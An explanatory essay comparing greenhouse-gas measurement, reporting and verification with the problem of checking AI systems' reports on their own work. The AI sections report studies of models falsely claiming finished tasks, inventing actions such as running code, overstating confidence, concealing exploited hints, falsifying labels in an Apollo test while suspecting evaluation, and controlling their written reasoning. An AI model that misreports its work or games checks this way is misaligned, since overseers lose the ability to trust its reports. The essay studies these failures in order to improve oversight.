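# What Greenhouse-Gas Measurement, Reporting and Verification Can Teach About Checking AI Self-Reports

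## What is an emissions MRV regime, and what is an AI self-report?

Measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) is the set of rules by which emitters of greenhouse gases quantify and declare their emissions and someone else checks the figures. Carbon taxes, markets in emission permits and international climate agreements all depend on it. According to *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026), 80 carbon-pricing schemes covered roughly 28% of the world's emissions in early 2025. The emitter itself typically supplies the first figure for its emissions.

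An AI self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own actions, confidence, reasons, rule-breaking or dispositions. For example, a programming assistant that has worked unattended for six hours might finish with a summary of what it changed, which tests it ran and what it left undone. The person reading that summary often has no other account of the work. Emissions regulators have spent decades learning how far to trust figures from parties with an interest in distorting them. Little published work compares their experience with the problem of AI self-reports, so most of the parallels between the two are inferences from how each works rather than established findings.

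### A power plant's year

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), launched in 2005, is the oldest and largest market in emission permits. It covers more than 12,000 plants, airlines and shipping companies in 30 countries, and about 40% of the EU's emissions. The EU issues a limited and shrinking number of tradable allowances. Each allowance permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another gas, and every operator must hand back one for each tonne it emitted. As an example, this section follows a hypothetical coal-fired plant's emissions for 2025.

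Before January the operator needed an approved monitoring plan. Under the EU's monitoring regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2025), the plan documents how that particular plant will determine its emissions, who is responsible for each procedure and where the records are kept. It has to cover start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies as well as ordinary running. The national regulator, which the regulation calls the "competent authority", must approve the plan and any significant change to it, such as a switch of method. An operator therefore cannot wait to see which method gives the lowest number and then choose that one.

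An operator can either measure the concentration and flow of the gas continuously with instruments in the chimney or calculate emissions from the fuel. These are the two main methods, and nearly all operators calculate their emissions. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025) reports that only 274 installations, or 3.2%, used continuous measurement, which requires money and expertise that many smaller operators lack.

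Calculation multiplies activity data by an emission factor, an assumed quantity of gas per unit of activity. Suppose the plant burned 400,000 tonnes of coal in 2025, and laboratory analysis of samples gave 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal:

400,000 t coal × 2.4 t CO₂ per t coal = 960,000 t CO₂

Real calculations add corrections, for instance for carbon left unburned in the ash, but this multiplication determines most of the result. It is also the main source of possible error, since its accuracy depends on the coal scales and the samples. Large plants generally have to analyze their own fuel, while small ones may use standard factors from published tables.

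How accurate the scales must be depends partly on cost. An operator can avoid a more accurate method by showing that it would cost more than its benefit, which the regulation calculates as the gain in accuracy times the yearly emissions from that fuel times €80. If new scales would cut the uncertainty in the invented plant's coal weight from 2.5% to 1.5%, the benefit is 1% of 960,000 tonnes at €80 per tonne, or €768,000. Scales that cost more than that per year, including depreciation, are an unreasonable expense. Operators do use this exemption. In 2024, 97 of the largest plants, about 17% of their class, fell short of the most accurate method on at least one parameter for a major fuel or material.

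A bottom-up estimate of emissions is either calculated from activity data, such as fuel burned, and emission factors, or measured by meters at the source, such as in a chimney. A top-down estimate uses instruments on satellites, aircraft or towers to measure gas in the atmosphere, and a model of the winds to infer how much a source released. It doesn't rely on the operator's report. The EU's annual cycle for plants does not require a top-down estimate, so verification there relies largely on records that the operator keeps.

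### How wrong may a report be?

Once the operator has its figure, it hires a verifier, a firm that a national accreditation body has examined and licensed. The operator pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2024 there were 94 accredited verifiers for installations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets out their duties. The verifier must be independent of both operator and regulator, and must trace the reported total back to its original sources. For the invented plant, it checks the 400,000 tonnes against scale readings and coal invoices, checks the factor of 2.4 against laboratory certificates, and redoes the multiplication. Normally it also visits the site to inspect the instruments, interview staff and look for anything the report leaves out, such as a second boiler. Before the verifier signs, a reviewer who took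 no part in the work goes through the file.

The verifier is looking for misstatements. A misstatement is any omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data beyond the measurement uncertainty that the rules allow, and it makes no difference whether anyone intended it. Since no large data set is free of errors, the regulation also fixes a materiality level, the size above which misstatements, singly or added together, become material and the report can no longer pass as satisfactory. In the text in force on 1 January 2025 the level depended on the size of the plant:

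- 5% of total reported emissions for category A plants (up to 50,000 tonnes a year) and category B plants (above 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes);
- 2% for category C plants (above 500,000 tonnes).

The invented plant reported 960,000 tonnes, which puts it in category C with a limit of 19,200 tonnes. Suppose the laboratory had sampled unrepresentative coal and the correct factor was 2.5. True emissions would then be 1,000,000 tonnes, and the report would understate them by 40,000 tonnes. That is 4.2% of the reported figure and more than double the limit. At €80 an allowance, the error would save the operator €3.2 million. The same sampling mistake at a plant a tenth of the size would also come to 4.2%, but it would be within that plant's 5% limit.

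A misstatement under the limit is still material if it could affect how the regulator treats the report. A verifier may also reject a report over a small misstatement because of its nature or the circumstances. For example, a forged laboratory certificate covering 500 tonnes could be enough for rejection.

At the end, the operator receives an opinion given with reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". The verifier states positively that the report is free from material misstatement. Voluntary carbon markets often accept limited assurance instead. Dünnenberger and colleagues explain that under limited assurance the verifier does less testing and states only that nothing wrong came to its attention. This is a much weaker statement, but a hurried reader could take either one to mean "verified".

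An EU verifier can also refuse a satisfactory opinion if the operator leaves material misstatements uncorrected. It can also refuse without finding a false number, if it has too little evidence to judge or if departures from the monitoring plan make the figures too unclear to vouch for. In all these cases the regulator estimates the emissions itself, using conservative assumptions, and uses that figure instead of the operator's. It also makes its own estimate when a report is late. Regulators did this for 62 installations in 2024, about 0.55% of the total.

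The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* gives the rest of the calendar. The operator had to submit its verified report for 2025 to the regulator by 31 March 2026. Regulators also run their own checks on the reports, and in 18 countries they inspected some plants on site in 2024. The operator then had to surrender 960,000 allowances by 30 September 2026. For each missing allowance, the operator pays a €100 penalty, which rises with inflation, and still owes the allowance. The authorities also publish the operator's name.

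According to the European Commission, operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. This is strong evidence of punctuality but weaker evidence of accuracy, because the figure compares the allowances operators surrendered with the emissions they reported. A plant that understated its coal use by a tenth would still count toward the 99% if its verifier and regulator both missed it.

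### Countries and offset projects

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government reports a national inventory that adds up estimates for every sector, from power stations to cattle, mostly from national statistics and emission factors. International expert teams review the inventories, but they cannot fine anyone, and governments do not have to surrender allowances based on the result.

Offset projects differ in a more basic way, because a plant reports what it emitted, while an offset credit is a claim that a project emitted less, or removed more, than would have happened without it. As Dünnenberger and colleagues describe, a verifier first validates the project's design and later confirms the claimed reductions. But those reductions are calculated against a baseline that never existed. No instrument can measure how much carbon a forest would have held without the project, and over-crediting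 has been a persistent problem.

### Five kinds of AI self-report

An emissions verifier in the EU can nearly always ask for the scale readings. Whether someone checking an AI self-report can get comparable evidence depends on what the self-report is about, so the categories below group self-reports by subject. These categories are inferred from the emissions case and are not a standard scheme.

Of an AI's self-reports, those about its actions are most like a plant's emissions report. A coding agent, meaning a language model that issues commands which other software carries out, might end its work with "I ran the tests and all 212 passed." The surrounding software can log every command and result, so a reader can look up whether the test command ran and what came back. The log is good evidence only if the agent cannot edit it. Operators in China's national carbon market can similarly connect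 their monitoring equipment directly to the government's platform, so that readings need not pass through a report the operator writes. A reader can confirm from a reliable log that 212 tests passed, but not necessarily whether they tested anything that mattered.

A single statement of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure this contract allows early termination", can't be checked against a record. Even if the contract turns out not to allow it, the statement may still have been reasonable, because someone who is rightly 90% sure is still wrong about one time in ten. Checking requires many such statements and the correct answer for each. They can then be used to measure the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an AI system attaches 90% to 200 answers and 150 prove right, its accuracy is 75% and its calibration is off by 15 points.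 This result describes the system's general tendency, so the person with the contract can use it only to judge how much to discount the next "90%".

A stated reason is even harder to check. An AI system that screens loan applications might write, "I turned this one down because the income was too low." The decision is on file, but there is no separate record of its cause. Engineers can store the computation that produced the decision, but it is an enormous array of numbers that no one can yet read directly as a list of reasons. Any reasoning the system wrote out beforehand is another self-report. A checker can, however, raise the income, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, but changing the postcode reverses it, the stated reason was not faithful, meaning that it did not reflect the process that produced the decision.

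An admission of rule-breaking ("I edited the test file, although the instructions forbade it") usually refers to an action, so it can also be checked against the log, though the checker must judge what the rule covered. Unreported breaches are harder to check because the checker has to search the whole record instead of looking up one event. The EU's definition of a misstatement is useful here because it lists omissions first. Some breaches also leave little trace. If a system did a task badly on purpose, the log would show a poor result, just as it would after an honest failure.

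An AI system may also make statements about its goals or dispositions, such as "I would not resist being shut down." No record can exist of conduct in a situation that has not arisen. Such a statement is therefore closer to an offset credit than to a plant's emissions report, since the statement and the credit both concern events that nobody has observed. Researchers can stage a shutdown and watch what the system does, although they cannot rerun a forest's history to check a credit. But a staged test is informative only if the system behaves as it would in a real shutdown.

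The EU's 2% materiality level has no ready equivalent for any of the five. It requires a unit in which errors can be added up, such as tonnes of emissions, and there is no agreed way to say that a work summary was 2% wrong. The EU test also considers whether the misstatement could change how the recipient treats the report. That part needs no unit and looks easier to apply to AI self-reports.

The roles also match only partly. Developers, outside evaluators and other AI models all do some checking, but none has the established role that an accredited verifier has in the EU system. An empty cell in the table marks a role with no established counterpart in AI.

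| Role | Power plant in the EU ETS | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The plant's operator | The AI system itself |
| Meter | Coal scales and laboratory analyses, or instruments in the chimney | Log of commands and results, for actions and most rule-breaking only |
| Report | Annual emissions report, due by 31 March | Self-report, in no fixed form and often at the end of a task |
| Verifier | Accredited firm, independent of operator and regulator | |
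| Regulator | National competent authority | |
| Outside measurement | Gas readings from satellites, aircraft or towers, which the annual cycle does not require | |

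## How accurate are AI systems' reports about their own behavior?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of an AI self-report only when they know the truth from another source. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests in which they set the task and keep their own record of what happened. False reports are common in these tests, and they usually make the system's behavior look better than it was. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic make fewer false reports than older models did. The evidence is strongest for reports about actions and confidence, weaker for stated reasons, and sparse for internal states.

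### Claims of finished work

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a coding test that counts misleading final messages, such as reports of checks that never took place. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, produced these four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also set tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was broken, and counted the final messages that didn't mention the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra.

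Ratios like these show progress but not how often failures still happen, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also chose coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

OpenAI took a more ordinary sample of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past sessions, had each model write the next turn, and used another model to flag misbehavior. It flagged low-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Misreporting, such as exaggerating success or overstating confidence, accounts for only part of this category, which also includes faults such as ignoring instructions.

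Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a similar trend. It states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it completed a task. Under pressure, however, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to say something it knew to be false.

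Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's card. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes another finding from the same card, based on 886 real sessions of internal use: Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A low rate on a test evidently does not rule out such failures in daily work.

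Other tests have produced much higher rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. If every model skipped files at the average rate, roughly 40% to 65% of all runs would have ended in a misleading report. Runs with misleading reports were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that opened every file, so a reader who relied on the reports would have trusted the worse reviews.

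The denominator matters a lot when comparing such figures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where an agent's claims can be checked against what it changed in the apps' database. Among agents that signal explicitly when they are done, 75.8% of failures were false successes, meaning the agent claimed to have succeeded. At that rate, an agent that failed one task in ten would falsely report success on about 7.6% of all its tasks. Agents made more false claims on easier tasks, where they declared themselves finished after very little exploration. Other language models that judged the agents' transcripts could barely tell false success from real success, and the best scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

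Agents have also invented actions they could not have performed. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tool for running code. In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, Chowdhury and colleagues report that o3 still claimed to have run code, and in one conversation it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When testers questioned these claims, o3 often defended them with more invented detail. Asking the same system a follow-up question is therefore a poor way to check its first answer.

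### Stated confidence

Agents also overestimate their success when asked how likely it is that they succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents finished a task and then estimated the probability that they had succeeded. In the worst case, Google's Gemini estimated 77% on average, but its real success rate was 22%.

Checking stated confidence takes a lot of work when people have to grade every answer. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) avoided this by using Contexto, a word game that hides a target word and ranks every valid guess by how similar its usage is to the target's. The target has rank 1, and the worst rank in the experiment was 79,552. Every guess, however bad, therefore gets an exact grade immediately.

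The researchers placed a model inside an evolutionary search, a program that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes variations on them. The search began with 15 candidates, each consisting of a category and three words. In each of up to 50 rounds, the program kept the five best candidates so far, and the model altered each of them and combined the top two. For every new candidate, the model also gave a short reason for its choice and a probability that its guess would rank in the top 100.

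In one case the hidden word was "fever". The model gave its proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but the best word it offered ranked 5,053rd.

The experiment consisted of 200 runs with three fairly small open models: Qwen-3 14B, Gemma-4 12B and Ministral-3 14B. They produced 12,249 self-reports, of which the game could grade 11,976. Asking for reports might have changed how the models played, so 25 of the runs didn't ask for them. The models solved just as many games in these runs as in 25 matching runs with reports, and the number of guesses did not detectably differ.

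All three models greatly overstated their chances:

| Model | Average stated chance | Observed success | Overstatement | Calibration error (lower is better) | Correlation of confidence with rank (more negative is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 times | 0.363 | −0.230 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 times | 0.652 | −0.450 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 times | 0.594 | −0.211 |

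The last two columns give each model's median across its runs, and they measure different abilities. The correlation measures discrimination, the ability to give better proposals higher confidence than worse ones. A model can do this even if all its confidence scores are too high.

To measure calibration, Pan and colleagues sorted the reports into ten bins by stated probability and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of guesses that succeeded. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

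ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in a bin, n is the total number of reports, p_b is the bin's average stated probability and y_b is its observed success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 reports. It states an 80% probability of success for 60 of them, and 15% of those succeed. It states 40% for the other 40, and 5% of those succeed. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.53, which is very high. Its discrimination is still useful, because the reports it rated at 80% succeeded three times as often as those it rated at 40%.

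Gemma had the same combination, with the best ranking of its own proposals among the three models and the worst calibration. It ranked proposals better than Qwen in nine of the ten games but was worse calibrated in all ten. A supervisor choosing which of several Gemma proposals to try first would benefit from its stated confidence, but would be wrong most of the time if they took a stated 75% literally.

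Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to correct. A coal scale that always read double would still show which delivery was heavier, and anyone who knew of the fault could halve the readings. Similarly, a supervisor with enough graded reports could relabel a model's "80%" as 15%. Relabeling would not help if the reports carried no information about which proposals were better. In 11 of 47 Qwen runs, the stated confidence had no usable relation to rank.

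The correction may also not carry over when the software around the same model changes. Pan and colleagues also ran Qwen without the evolutionary search, letting it guess one word after another. Its calibration error over all reports rose from 0.377 to 0.421. Differences in the difficulty of the situations accounted for about 40% of the rise, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

One word game and three small models are a narrow basis for conclusions about frontier systems. Larger models may be better calibrated, though the Gemini result suggests that they can have the same problem. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also describes that model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. That finding comes from experts' assessments of research tasks and has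 no error rate.

### Stated reasons

A stated reason can sound sensible and still have played no part in the decision. In the word game, a reason could not have influenced the proposal it came with, because the model wrote the words first and the reason afterwards. But the reason could have influenced the next proposal, because when the model later altered a candidate, its instructions included the reason it had given for the earlier version.

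To test this, Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps and varied only the inherited reason, giving the model the genuine reason, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length, or nothing. If the reasons mattered, the genuine ones should have led to better words.

Including the genuine reason with a proposal made no detectable difference to its rank. Proposals with the genuine reason ranked an estimated 73 places worse than those with an unrelated reason, 50 places worse than those with none, and no differently from those with filler, but all three estimates were compatible with no effect. They were also compatible with a benefit of up to about 250 ranks, which is small in a vocabulary of nearly 80,000 words but could matter for a guess that is already close to the target. The result does not show whether reasons written before a model acts make a difference, and many current systems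 write out long reasoning before they answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen and colleagues, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In these cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and current rates may be quite different.

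The method is less dated than the numbers. It works like the loan example in the previous section and doesn't require anyone to read the model's internal computation. But a checker has to guess in advance which influence to vary, and a real decision may depend on something nobody thought to test.

### Rule-breaking and internal states

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models disclose cheating. They trained a model in six settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

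Newer models break rules less often in some tests, but they don't always admit it when they do. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which a model labels data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not treat the low rate as strong evidence of honesty, partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test.

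Reports about internal states are the hardest to check, since there is normally no known correct answer to compare them with. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created one in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had put the thought there, he knew what an accurate report would be.

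Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the most favorable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The model sometimes named the concept before it had written anything related to it, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. At least some reports about internal states therefore draw on those states. But the model still missed about four injections in five, so its reports cannot replace direct measurement, and the test covered only simple concepts.

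Questions about preferences or feelings are very different from questions about behavior. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern it expressed most often was that its self-reports might not be valid. It frequently noted that it might answer positively only because its training had taught it to. That remark is sensible, but it is also a self-report and could be a product of the same training.

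### Missing facts, errors and rewards

An AI system may make a false report because it has no access to the fact, because it makes an error, or because training has rewarded it for looking successful. Similarly, a coal plant may have no scale, misread the scale it has, or understate how much coal it burns to save on allowances. This parallel is an inference, but it matters because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a penalty for false figures won't make a plant's reports accurate if it can't weigh its coal.

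o3 probably invented some of its accounts because it no longer had access to its earlier reasoning. As Transluce pointed out, OpenAI's software discarded the model's reasoning after each reply. When a user then asked how it had found an answer, the model produced a plausible account anyway. Because language models learn from text written by people, and people run code on laptops, that account could describe a laptop that didn't exist.

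Simple errors are harder to recognize, but random ones should sometimes make the work look worse than it was. In the word game, the models were overconfident at every probability level they used. Lack of feedback doesn't explain that either, because the version of Qwen that guessed one word at a time could see the rank of each earlier guess and was still overconfident. A steady bias need not come from a motive, though, since a model may have learned from easier tasks that its proposals usually work.

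Training rewards can bias a model's reports when a grader sees the final message but not the work behind it, because a confident claim of success may score better than an honest account of failure. When Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, tasks beyond its abilities, it sometimes claimed to have done them. They suggest that one of OpenAI's training methods could explain this. They note that when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether such a claim is a hallucination, flattery or deliberate deception, but they read o3-mini's written reasoning as showing intent.

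Deliberate lies seem to be rare. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that worked for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They made many false statements in their own favor, but the organizers noticed no case in which a model wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. This method would miss any intent to lie that a model didn't write down. That risk is growing, because newer models can control their written reasoning better. OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as thinking about an unrelated subject. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

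Experiments can separate the causes without relying on what the model writes about its intentions. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), every task includes a fixed message that a tool has failed, for instance that the program for running tests has crashed. If the model then writes that the tests passed, neither missing access nor poor skill with the tool can be the reason. Error remains possible, but a model is less likely to misread one plain failure message than to lose track of a six-hour session. Models that followed a structured policy for reporting evidence made far fewer unsupported claims and still gave useful answers. At least part of the problem therefore seems to lie in how models report, and instructions can change that.

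Similarly, when the agent in the file-review experiment falsely claimed a complete review, its context (the text it was working from) showed what it had opened. So the agent had the information it needed to report accurately, although it may have overlooked it.

Another approach, which Apollo used in its labeling test, is to hold the facts constant and change what a false report would achieve. In 20,000 further runs, the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified no labels in these runs, though at the earlier rate it would have done so in about 34. The task was equally difficult in both conditions, so neither error nor missing access is a good explanation for the difference. Astra appears to have falsified labels for a purpose, but that purpose may have been to protect AI models, not to look successful. Researchers therefore have more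 motives to test for than the desire to look successful. They can also examine signals inside a model, and developers have begun training models to confess.

In the word game, Pan and colleagues found no evidence that the simpler remedy of rewarding good results would also make reports more accurate. Across 1,214 rounds of selection, the reports accompanying proposals that the search kept and those it discarded did not differ detectably in accuracy. Nor did proposals with accurate reports tend to produce others with accurate reports. Across 1,018 pairs of parents and offspring, the correlation in probability error was −0.023. Selection did improve the search itself. On one target word, the search solved all five games with selection, but only one when selection was random.

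The result shows that a process can get much better at its task while its reports stay as inaccurate as before. It can't show what happens when a developer trains a model on its successes, because the model never changed during these runs. Selection only decided which proposals the model would alter next.

Rewarding accurate reports directly creates a different problem. Pan and colleagues argue that once a stated probability affects which proposals survive, it becomes a target for optimization and is no longer an independent measure. They suggest grading some reports on proposals that never count toward selection, or hiding the grading from the model, but they have tested neither idea.

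## Why have self-reported and verified emissions figures been wrong?

Some emissions figures have been wrong because firms miscounted, and others because someone forged the evidence. Credit schemes have also used correct figures to pay for the wrong thing, or paid for reductions that nobody could measure. These failures need different remedies, and a verifier who checks a report against its records can catch only some of them.

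### Miscounting in Beijing

Before China launched a national carbon market, it tried out local ones in five cities and two provinces, starting in 2013. Each year the organizations in Beijing's market reported their own emissions. A verifier then worked out a second figure from energy records, coal invoices and utility bills, usually after a one-day visit. Researchers later obtained both figures for 403 organizations, including hospitals and universities as well as factories, for every year from 2012 to 2015. They measured the discrepancy between the two:

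discrepancy = (reported emissions − verified emissions) / verified emissions

Beijing's average discrepancy between self-reported and verified emissions fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, an inland province with more heavy industry, the average for the 63 firms for which both figures were available was 6% in 2014 and 5% in 2015, too small a change to rule out chance.

Most of Beijing's early discrepancies look like honest mistakes. The researchers read 1,612 verification reports and counted the errors that verifiers had found. The average fell from 3.7 errors per firm in 2012 to 1.9 in 2015. Errors from misunderstanding the rules fell from 1.6 to 0.7, and errors from inattention from 1.2 to 0.7. Firms had misread meters, forgotten equipment or miscounted which activities the rules covered. A few reported up to 1,000 times their verified emissions, mainly because they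 converted units wrongly. Even gas and electricity figures, which came from meters, were often far off at first, so good meters evidently don't prevent mistakes in filling in the form.

The market's rules also happened to allow a test of whether firms misreported for gain. Firms gained by overstating their 2012 emissions, which determined how many free allowances they would receive later, but from 2013 on they gained by understating their emissions. If firms had been learning to cheat, the discrepancies in their favor should have grown, but they shrank in 2014 and 2015. Apollo's labeling test, described in the previous section, similarly changed what a false report would achieve.

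For the first three years, the Beijing government assigned and paid the verifiers. For the 2015 reports, it let firms choose their verifiers and made them pay. This gave verifiers a reason to agree with the figures of the firms that paid them, so the researchers looked for signs of collusion.

Some verifiers appeared to be stricter than others. Moving from the largest verifier to one of the stricter ones shifted the discrepancy by an estimated 6 percentage points against the firm, so firms could gain by shopping around for a lenient one. But an unfavorable result did not make a firm more likely to switch. Fewer than a third of firms changed verifier in 2015, and those that did were not moving to more lenient or lower-quality ones. Discrepancies also did not differ detectably between firms that switched and firms that stayed.

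Beijing had introduced another safeguard at the same time. Three independent experts rated every verification report, and verifiers with low ratings faced restrictions on future work. The government also paid a different verifier to revisit about a third of the firms and repeat the measurements, a test of the first verifier's truthfulness known as a backcheck. The backchecks found no manipulation either. From 2017, firms had to choose a new verifier every three years.

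These results are reassuring, but they don't show that letting firms pay their verifiers is harmless. They cover one year in a city with relatively strong government, and the backchecks may have kept the verifiers honest. The discrepancy also compares a firm's figure only with the verifier's figure, not with actual emissions. If a verifier accepts a forged coal test, the discrepancy is zero even though both figures are wrong. A shrinking discrepancy could mean that verifiers had stopped looking closely, although firms more likely learned the rules, since errors from misunderstanding them fell.

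### Forged coal tests

China opened its national market in July 2021, at first only for power companies. On 14 March 2022 the environment ministry publicly accused four firms of fraud or negligence, as S&P Global (2022) reported. The firms did different jobs, and the accusations reach every stage between the coal pile and the verified report:

| Firm | Job | The ministry's accusation |
|---|---|---|
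| Zhongtan Nengtou | Advised power companies on their reports | Altered data, forged coal tests and told clients to submit fake samples |
| Liaoning Dongmei | Tested coal | Put false dates on samples and tests |
| SinoCarbon | Verified reports | Had reports signed by people who had not done the checks, and ignored obvious fraud |
| Qingdao Xinuo | Verified reports | Mainly walked around and took pictures on site, and claimed to have checked records that did not exist |

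SinoCarbon replied that COVID-19 quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three did not answer S&P Global's questions. SinoCarbon's second explanation, if true, points to a general weakness in verification. A verifier that traces a total back to a laboratory certificate has done what the rules require, but the total is still unreliable if the certificate is false.

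Companies could save money by forging coal samples, because those without samples had to calculate their emissions with a costlier default value. The market's first compliance period ran from July to December 2021, but companies had to pay for surplus emissions from 2019 and 2020. To calculate those emissions from its own coal, a company needed monthly samples from those years, and some companies hadn't kept them. According to the ministry, Zhongtan Nengtou knew this and advised them to prepare fake ones.

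A company without samples had to assume that its coal contained 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat, which is high for ordinary coal. Consider an invented plant that burned 400,000 tonnes of coal, with 20 gigajoules of heat in each tonne, and suppose that honest tests would have found 0.027 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. Multiplying by 44/12 converts carbon to carbon dioxide:

With honest tests: 8,000,000 GJ × 0.027 × 44/12 = 792,000 t CO₂

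With the default: 8,000,000 GJ × 0.03356 × 44/12 ≈ 984,000 t CO₂

The missing samples would add about 192,000 tonnes to the plant's reported emissions. At an assumed price of 50 yuan per allowance, that would cost the plant up to 9.6 million yuan, far more than a forged certificate. A forged result of 0.027 might make the reported total more accurate, but someone willing to invent a test result has little reason not to go below the true value.

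A good argument for a high default is that it gives companies a reason to measure. EU regulators also use conservative assumptions when they have to estimate a plant's emissions themselves. But a high default works only if the company can still obtain real evidence and the verifier can recognize fake evidence. In 2021 nobody could sample coal that a plant had burned two years earlier.

The environment ministry lowered the default by 8.1%, to 0.03085, in June 2022 and made the reporting procedures more flexible. S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022) attributes the falsification to the high default, though it relies heavily on SinoCarbon, which had an interest in that explanation. For the invented plant, the new default cuts the excess from 192,000 tonnes to 113,000. The 8.1% reduction therefore removes about 41% of the reward for forgery,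 because the reward depends on the gap between the default and the true value.

The ministry sent out 31 working groups in late 2021 to supervise coal sampling and check production data. Some of Zhongtan Nengtou's projects had several versions of the same coal test with different values. Inconsistencies like these can expose a forgery even when each document looks genuine.

The early penalties were small. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* describes sanctions by several provinces, including Shanxi, which penalized four of its 63 companies, and Anhui, which fined one of its 69 companies 20,000 yuan. The hypothetical plant would save 480 times that fine. If it could keep that money, forgery would be profitable even if detection were certain.

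China later made the legal risk of carbon data fraud much greater. In August 2023 its highest court and top prosecutors issued an interpretation that applies the crime of falsifying documentary evidence to agencies responsible for such fraud, according to CGTN's *China's carbon market forbids data fraud, says official*. CGTN is a state broadcaster reporting the ministry's own account, so the article is good evidence that the rule exists but not that fraud declined.

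The default value suggests a risk for AI oversight, though this is an inference. Suppose a developer's software counts every coding task without a passing test as a failure. If the test program has crashed, an agent can pass only by inventing a result. To encourage honest reports, a grader should score "I could not run the tests" above an invented pass, and must be able to tell when a pass is invented.

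### Correct figures and a bad incentive

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of a chemical used in cooling systems. One tonne of it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, rich countries bought credits to pay for emission cuts in developing countries. Some of the money went to factories that stopped releasing HFC-23.

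Atmospheric measurements confirmed that emissions fell between 2005 and 2010 by about as much as the reports implied. But the credits may have rewarded factories for making more of the gas in the first place, as atmospheric chemist Kieran Stanley explains in SciTechDaily's *Reports of Huge Reductions in This Potent Greenhouse Gas Are Wrong* (2020). Later measurements contradicted the near-total cuts that China and India reported by 2017.

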